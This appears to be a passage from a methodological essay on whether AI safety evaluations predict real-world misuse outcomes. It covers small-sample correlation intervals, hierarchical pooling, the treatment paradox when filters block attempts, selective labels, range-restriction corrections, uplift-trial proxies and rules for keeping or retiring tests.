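The researchers finished designing the simulation before comparing it with the human studies, except that they set the mix of traits among the simulated people using what the human participants had reported about themselves. A company testing a new interviewer before launch would have to guess that mix or take it from earlier surveys, so its predictions might be worse.

Many real people also hid their discomfort, staying polite during the interview and complaining in the survey afterward. Simulated people tended to say outright that they didn't want to discuss something, so the AI interviewer changed the subject with them but kept pressing the real people. A simulation can therefore miss a problem because its users are franker than real ones.

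The study has only fifteen pairs, and they aren't independent because the same five interviewers and three topics recur. Treating them as independent gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.85 for the true correlation for comfort. All five interviewers also ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the study shows that the simulation can compare different instructions and software around a model, but not that it can compare different models.

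### Which kinds of test have been checked

| Study | Test | Outcome | Sample | Result | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | Biology benchmarks | Novices complete core laboratory tasks | 153 people | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Contrast |
| Forecasts for the same trial | Estimates by experts and superforecasters | Same | Same | 27% forecast for the AI group, 5.2% observed | True pair, but not of a test |
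| METR, productivity | Coding benchmarks | Time that programmers take | 16 people, 246 tasks | 19% longer with AI in early 2025, perhaps shorter since | Contrast |
| METR, merging | Automated tests of code | Maintainers' opinion of the same code | 296 changes | About half of the passing changes rejected | True pair, at one point in time |
| Bhimani and colleagues | Clinicians' calls to a medical agent | None | Over 307,000 calls | 99.38% correct advice in the last version | Test only |
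| *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* | Earlier simulated consultations | Supervised conversations with patients | 100 patients | No emergencies to test it on | Contrast |
| Ivey and colleagues | Simulated interviews | Interviews with paid participants | 15 pairs, 450 people | Average correlation of 0.86 | True pair |

The tests that predicted outcomes best were those that most resembled them, such as simulated interviews and, for some kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI's replayed chats. Exam-style questions were the worst predictors of what people could do with a model's help. This pattern rests on a handful of studies. A drawback of tests that closely resemble their outcomes is that both are more likely to be scored by the same grader.

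Most of the outcomes in the table are common and harmless, and the people involved had no reason to hide them. None of these studies compares a hacking test with real attacks, and none is a government institute's review of what happened after one of its own evaluations. The biology trial comes closest to the dangerous abilities that matter most in release decisions, but it measured a safe substitute for the dangerous outcome.

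Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that researchers rarely connect large-scale tests of models with small studies of how people use them. They propose a shared facility in which large panels of remote participants would do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, and staff would turn the results into indicators that can be compared across settings. Such a facility could measure outcomes for many models in the same way, which none of the studies above can do. For high-stakes risks, though, it would also use safe substitute tasks, so someone would still have to check whether results on those tasks predict real outcomes.

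## Estimating whether an evaluation predicts outcomes, and revising it

Suppose the institute in the ten-day example tests two models a year for five years and links each version of its test to the next. It then has ten records, each pairing a test score with a rate of confirmed misuse. It can calculate the correlation between scores and rates, but with only ten records the result will be very uncertain.

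### How much ten paired records can settle

Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval for a correlation r based on n independent pairs:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

If r is 0.5 and n is 10, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.19 to 1.29. Converting both ends back into correlations gives −0.19 to 0.86. The test could be an excellent predictor, or models with higher scores could cause slightly less misuse.

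| Independent pairs | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |

At two models a year, the institute would need 25 years to collect 50 pairs.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, describe how a small sample misled them. They compared a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behavior in transcripts with one that checks whether models carry out harmful tasks. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless transcripts tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They were comparing tests with other tests, but a small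 sample could easily mislead in the same way when comparing a test with outcomes.

Ten records are more useful for checking the forecasts themselves. If the institute's 80% intervals are accurate, about eight of the ten should contain the observed rate. Five or fewer would contain it only about 3% of the time, so seeing that few would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. If all ten observed rates were above the forecast medians, the forecasts would almost certainly be too low.

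A single record can be enough to reject a forecast if the exposure is large, as with OpenAI's forecast for hate in GPT-5.4's replies, but it can't show whether the method usually errs in that direction.

### Ten models may count as three

Fisher's interval assumes independent pairs, but models from one developer have a lot in common. Jukiewicz found that models from the same company graded programming assignments in similar ways, though *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) notes that the study covers only one kind of task. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 across 18 models. When they left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

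A common approximation for the number of independent releases is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

Here n is the number of releases, m is the number from each developer, a is the share of the variation in scores that lies between developers, and b is the same share for the part of the outcome that the score doesn't explain. If two developers each supply five releases and a and b are both 0.7, the effective number of releases is 10 / 2.96, or about 3.4.

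With enough developers, analysts can avoid guessing these shares by resampling whole developers instead of single models. Wang and colleagues did this for their largest correlation. After adjusting for general knowledge, two measures of whether a model complies with harmful requests correlated at 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Treating the 19 models as independent would have given an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

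Time causes a similar problem. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found two groups among 409 models based on their benchmark results, one of 302 mostly older and weaker models and one of 107 newer and stronger ones. Misuse may also rise over the years for reasons unrelated to any particular model, such as more people learning to use AI for hacking. A test score and a misuse rate that both rise every year will correlate even if neither affects the other. The institute should therefore also compare changes between successive models from the same developer, as researchers do with surrogate endpoints, to see whether larger increases in score precede larger increases in misuse.

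The tasks within a test may not be independent either. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) examined several popular benchmarks and found clusters of similar prompts in all of them. If ten of the institute's 50 hacking tasks use the same kind of flaw, a model that can exploit it may solve all ten. The standard error of about seven percentage points for 50 tasks would then be too small.

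### Pooling releases, categories and evaluators

The institute could get more out of its few records by combining them with other people's, or with its own records on other harms. If it simply merged everything, it would have to assume that a test of hacking skill predicts misuse exactly as well as a test of fraud predicts fraud. Keeping everything separate would leave it with ten records or fewer in each category. A hierarchical model is a compromise, in which the categories can differ but are assumed to resemble each other to some degree. A simple version is:

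log(outcome rate) = category + developer + evaluator + slope × score + error

The category, developer and evaluator each get their own adjustment, and the slope can differ between categories. The model estimates how much the slopes typically vary and pulls each one toward the average, with a stronger pull on those that rest on little data:

pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

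Here s is the standard error of the category's own slope, and t is the typical spread of slopes between categories. Suppose we estimate from the hacking records alone that solving ten more tasks adds 1.4 to the logarithm of the misuse rate, about a fourfold increase in the rate. The standard error of this slope is 0.6. Across all categories, the average slope is 0.5 and the spread is 0.3. Then w is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, and the pooled slope is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.68, so ten more tasks would about double the rate. Unless we have good reason to think hacking is unusual, this is a better guess than a fourfold increase.

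With only three or four categories, the estimate of the spread t is little more than a guess. The institute should report the forecast with and without pooling, and explain any large difference to the officials who rely on the forecast.

A model of this kind can produce estimates that no data support. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to scores from nine agent benchmarks, linked by the AI models and agent software that several of them share. It warns that when two groups of results have nothing in common, the model's starting assumptions can still yield an estimate, but cannot provide evidence about how the groups compare. If the US institute tested only OpenAI's models and the UK institute only Anthropic's, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the institutes or the developers. Testing even a few of the same models at both institutes would link their results.

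The same paper points out that adding tasks reduces only the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Going from 50 to 500 hacking tasks would make each model's score more precise, but the institute would still have ten releases.

Evaluators also need to pool only outcomes of the same kind. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed studies of AI in hiring but didn't average their results, because the tasks and outcomes were so different that a combined figure would make them look comparable when they weren't. Evaluators likewise can't sensibly combine confirmed misuse cases and patient satisfaction into one rate. But the ratio between the observed and forecast rates has no units, so they could still combine those ratios across categories to learn how wide their intervals should be.

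### When a good test looks wrong

Suppose a test implies that a model would cause 40 misuse cases in 90 days without a filter. The developer responds by adding a filter that blocks 95% of attempts, and investigators then confirm two cases. The test was right, and the count was low because of the filter. Comparing 40 with 2 without accounting for the filter would make the test's estimate look 20 times too high.

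Dividing the two observed cases by the share that got through gives an estimate of the original number, 2 / 0.05 = 40. This estimate depends heavily on the block rate. It would be 20 if the filter actually blocked 90% of attempts, and 100 if it blocked 98%. Chance adds more uncertainty, because two observed cases are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. Even if the filter blocked exactly 95% of attempts, the number without it could be anywhere from about 5 to 144.

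Medical researchers call a version of this problem the treatment paradox. A prediction model might estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack without treatment, so that doctors can decide whom to treat. If researchers check the model on patients who received treatment, it will seem to overestimate risk. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated this in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, using a model that was correct by design. When half the patients got a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome, 76% as many events occurred as the model predicted. When three-quarters got a treatment that cut the odds by 70%, the figure was 49%.

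They also tested corrections. Leaving out the treated patients worked if doctors had chosen whom to treat at random. If doctors favored high-risk patients, the researchers first had to give more weight to untreated patients who resembled the treated ones. This failed in two situations that could easily arise with AI. When doctors treated nearly everyone above a fixed level of risk, there were too few untreated high-risk patients to stand in for the treated ones. When doctors relied on a strong risk factor that was missing from the records, the correction made the results worse, leaving 38% of the expected events, compared with 76% without it.

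The institute's forecast sheet has such a fixed level, since it restricts any model with a median forecast of 1 or more. No model with a high score goes into general release, so there are no such releases to weight more heavily. The records may also omit the developer's reasons for strengthening a filter, such as a customer complaint.

A better approach is to measure what the filter stopped. Suppose it blocked attempts from 1,900 accounts. Investigators could randomly sample 200, replay their requests in a closed environment with the filter off, and count how often the model writes working attack code. If it does so for four accounts, the estimate for all 1,900 is 38 cases, with a standard error of about 19. Adding the two that got through gives 40. This estimate is rough, and it is probably too low because a real attacker would have continued the conversation, but it doesn't depend on a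 guess about how well the filter works.

The opposite error is harder to notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a medical prediction model can harm patients and still remain accurate once doctors use it, because the doctors' decisions bring about the predicted outcomes. Similarly, an AI developer might assign only a few investigators to a model because it scored low on a test. They would find few cases, which would seem to confirm the score. Fixing the investigators' hours in advance, as in the conditional release described earlier, prevents this.

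### Models that nobody releases

If a developer restricts or shelves a model because of its score, no one can observe the outcome of general release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes his work for a company that made small loans. He wanted to check an AI system against the decisions of human loan officers. He could look up whether the borrower repaid when the officers approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but not when they refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because no loan had been made.

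Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate a range instead of guessing how borrowers whose outcomes are unknown would have behaved. They first assume that all of these borrowers would have defaulted, and then that all would have repaid. The institute could do the same. Suppose it tested ten models and the developers restricted three because of their scores. Of the seven in general release, six stayed below the limit of 1 case per million account-months and one exceeded it, so the institute was right about six and wrong about one. Without further evidence about the restricted models, its accuracy across all ten is between 60%, if none of the three would have exceeded the limit, and 90%, if all three would have.

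Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining data from two groups of decision-makers. In the loan example, they would take the repaid loans from whichever group's records show more of them, and do the same for defaults. If one country restricts a model and another allows it, the second country's data could fill some of the gap. But the method assumes that a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcomes of others. Attackers who lose access to one model may switch to another, so the second country's count might include people who came from the first.

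### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

Withholding the riskiest models also makes a test look like a weaker predictor than it is. Among basketball professionals, height predicts scoring only weakly, partly because almost all of them are tall. If the institute has outcomes only for models that solved between 10 and 30 tasks, it will see a weaker correlation than it would across the full range. Psychologists call this range restriction and have studied it in hiring, where employers learn about job performance only from the applicants they hire.

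The usual correction bears the name of the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

corrected r = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation of scores among all tested models divided by the standard deviation among released models. If the correlation among released models is 0.30 and U is 2, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √1.27, or about 0.53.

The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, including in the range with no outcomes. This is a strong assumption for hacking skill, because misuse might jump once a model can carry out a whole attack rather than only parts of one. The correction also adds no data, so the estimate remains very uncertain. With ten released models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from −0.41 to 0.78, and correcting both ends gives −0.66 to 0.93.

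For decades, this correction led hiring researchers to considerably overestimate how well many widely used tests predict job performance, according to *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The formula was sound, but researchers could calculate U only from studies in which employers tested applicants and then hired some of them. They applied that U to every study, including the roughly 80% in which current employees took the test. These employees had almost never been hired on the basis of that test, so their scores were nearly as spread out as applicants' scores. One review of cognitive ability tests in Europe raised an average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62 by correcting for both range restriction and unreliable performance ratings, although 78% of its studies were of current employees.

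Sackett and colleagues show that when employers choose people on some basis other than the test being studied, the right correction for range restriction is usually below 10%. Without good data on the spread of scores, they recommend not correcting at all, since a slight underestimate does less harm than a large overestimate. Their approach lowered most validity estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a commentary, disagrees and calls the recommendation "sensational". In a later article, Sackett and colleagues concede to other critics that range restriction can have a large effect if the test is very similar to the employer's actual selection method and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten.

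An AI institute has two advantages over those researchers. It can calculate U directly if it archived the scores of the models that developers withheld, and it can ask why each model was withheld. If the developer withheld a model because of this particular test, a correction from 0.30 to 0.53 may be fair. If the reason was cost or a different kind of risk, the corrected figure should be closer to 0.33. The critics' exception may be more common in AI than in hiring, because strong models tend to do well on many tests. The institute should report the uncorrected figure first and the corrected one next to it.

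### Harms that have not happened

The worst harms may have no observed cases. If an event hasn't occurred in N independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/N, because the chance of seeing none at that rate is about 5%. Zero confirmed cases in 60 million account-months would put the limit at 0.05 per million account-months. If investigators find only one case in four, the limit rises to 0.2 per million.

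The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Most accounts belong to people who would never try to make a weapon. If 200 users tried and all failed, the upper limit on the risk would be 3/200, or 1.5% per person who tries, which isn't very reassuring. Ten releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a risk of about one in four per release.

Evaluators can instead measure events that would come before the harm.

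| Substitute | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked attempts | How many people ask for dangerous help | Filters also block harmless questions, and skilled attackers may avoid being noticed |
| Near misses | How far attempts get before something stops them | Someone has to notice them, and it may be unclear what stopped them |
| Uplift trials | How much better people do with the model than without it | Volunteers do safe tasks in place of dangerous ones |

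Multiplying these measurements together can give a misleading estimate. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model for some serious crime. Separate studies find that 5% of them can get past the safeguards, 10% could get working help from the model, and 2% would carry out the crime if they had that help. Multiplying gives an estimate of 0.1 crimes a year.

But the same people may be good at every step. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 are skilled and determined, with a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, a 90% chance of getting working help and an 80% chance of carrying out the crime. The other 980 succeed just often enough to give the averages above. The 20 would then commit about seven crimes a year, some 70 times the first estimate. Anyone who measures the steps separately should also measure them among the most capable users.

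Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift trials should become a standard part of safety testing. They recommend comparing three conditions: people working with only ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the success of people with the model divided by the success of people without it.

The trials they found are weak. Of the nine entries in their table, four give no sample size and four give no ratio. The reported ratios run from 0.94, for teams planning a biological attack, to 2.5, for people who drafted plans to acquire biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. Results also vary between trials of the same model. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card reported a ratio of 2.1 on such plans, and a later trial of the model gave 1.5.

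Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. The trial with 153 novices didn't show whether AI helped a little or not at all, but its interval for the ratio ended at 2.62, well below five, so it is still evidence against an increase that large.

They also propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running a trial only when the predicted uplift is high. That would save a lot of time, but their table contains only nine ratios, from four tasks. A regression with several benchmarks as predictors would fit those nine numbers closely even if the benchmarks were irrelevant.

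### Is a correlation of 0.25 enough?

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so an uplift trial uses a safe proxy task instead. To test whether such a proxy is good enough, Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks and calculating the correlation across the pairs. They recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which they say is based on behavioral science standards.

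A correlation of 0.25 is a low bar. If both measures follow a bell curve, a result in the top half on the proxy has a 58% chance of being in the top half on the target, compared with 50% by chance. The proxy would account for about 6% of the variation in the target. The main text of the same paper suggests a stricter standard, an R² above 0.25 on new data, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5 and a chance above 67%.

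A weak predictor can still be worthwhile for an employer who hires hundreds of people, because a small advantage adds up. But an institute makes a few release decisions a year, and one bad mistake could outweigh many good decisions.

The threshold also doesn't account for sample size. With ten independent pairs, a proxy with a true correlation of zero would reach 0.25 by chance about one time in four, and a good proxy with a true correlation of 0.5 would fall short about one time in five. It takes about 62 pairs for the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.25 to exclude zero.

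When a target task is too dangerous to test, nobody can collect the target half of the pairs. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest scoring how similar two tasks are, checking proxies on safe targets, and using the similarity score to judge whether a proxy would also work for a dangerous target. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They chose the numbers in their formula for illustration, and the formula gives an implausible 68% chance of validity to a proxy with a similarity of zero. Scoring similarity is a reasonable idea, but no data support it yet.

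The minimum correlation should depend on the decision. A proxy with a correlation of 0.25 could help an institute choose which models to test more thoroughly, since a wrong choice wastes only a few weeks of staff time. But even 0.5 seems too low for clearing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. In both cases the minimum should apply to the lower end of the interval, because otherwise a small study could meet it by chance.

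### When to keep, adjust or retire a test

After several releases, the institute has to decide what to do with its test. It should write the rules for that decision before it sees the outcomes, because a developer would like to drop a test that delays its releases, and the staff who built the test may want to keep it.

| What the records show | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Intervals contain the outcome about as often as they should, and forecasts beat the previous model's rate | Keep the test and the forecasts |
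| Observed rates miss in the same direction by a similar factor | Keep the tasks and multiply the forecasts by that factor |
| Some kinds of task seem to track outcomes better than others | Reweight by kind of task, cautiously |
| After about ten records, forecasts are no better than the previous model's rate | Stop using the score for that decision, but keep running the test while a replacement gathers records |
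| Most models solve everything, the tasks have leaked, or a model can score well without the skill | Retire the test now |

Before applying any of these rules, the staff should rule out other reasons for a miss, such as a score that changes when the evaluation is rerun, a different model version, or a filter that blocked most attempts.

The second rule is the easiest to apply. If the observed rates for four releases were 1.8, 2.1, 1.6 and 2.0 times the forecasts, staff can multiply the next forecast by about 1.9. The error is large but consistent, so the test is still useful.

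Reweighting the tasks is riskier because, with 50 tasks and only ten records, some set of weights will almost always reproduce all ten outcomes, even if the scores are random numbers. The staff should therefore group the tasks into two or three skills and keep the weights close to equal unless the evidence is strong. They should judge the new weights only on later releases, because the weights were chosen to fit the old records.

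The previous model's rate is a demanding baseline for forecasts, and OpenAI's simulation didn't beat it across all 20 categories. An inexpensive general benchmark is another useful baseline. Wang and colleagues found that a mix of two general knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer service tasks, and that none of three safety benchmarks added detectable information. But a study with about 18 models could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so this finding doesn't justify retiring those benchmarks.

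The last rule in the table can be applied without outcome data. One of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined asks models to label transcripts as safe or unsafe. Its score, F1, combines the share of unsafe transcripts that a model labels unsafe with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the transcripts are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models they tested. The transcripts themselves may be fine, in which case only the scoring method would need to change.

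For severe harms, the institute should be quicker to abandon reassuring conclusions than alarming ones. Once a test has missed a real danger, the institute should no longer clear a model because of a low score on it. A high score still shows that the model can do the tasks, so it remains a good reason for more testing.

### Do many rough tests add up to anything?

A skeptic could argue that all this pooling is pointless, because combining rushed tests with patchy outcome data only accumulates noise. Whether that is true depends on whether the errors are shared. If k tests each have a correlation r with the outcome and a correlation c with one another, the correlation between their average and the outcome is:

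r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

If ten tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.57 with the outcome. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, that figure is only 0.33, so using all ten is barely better than using one. If none of the tests is related to the outcome, their average isn't either, however many there are. Averaging reduces errors that differ from test to test, but it can't remove a mistake that all the tests share, such as using exam questions to measure practical skill.

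Benchmark scores provide a little evidence on pooling. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering only about 10% of the possible combinations. The researchers hid some scores and tried to predict them, first from a curated set of ten benchmarks and then from the full collection. In the broader of their two comparisons, the full collection did better by 0.024 on their measure (95% interval 0.002 to 0.050), so the messy extra data helped, but only a little. The hidden scores were also benchmark results, which are probably easier to predict from benchmarks than real outcomes are.

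The skeptic is right about records that lack the model version, the exposure or the state of the safeguards. Ten complete records are more useful than a hundred of these, and adding more of them could make the pooled estimate worse. Developers with strong filters would keep reporting high scores with low misuse, so the estimate would become more precise around the wrong value.
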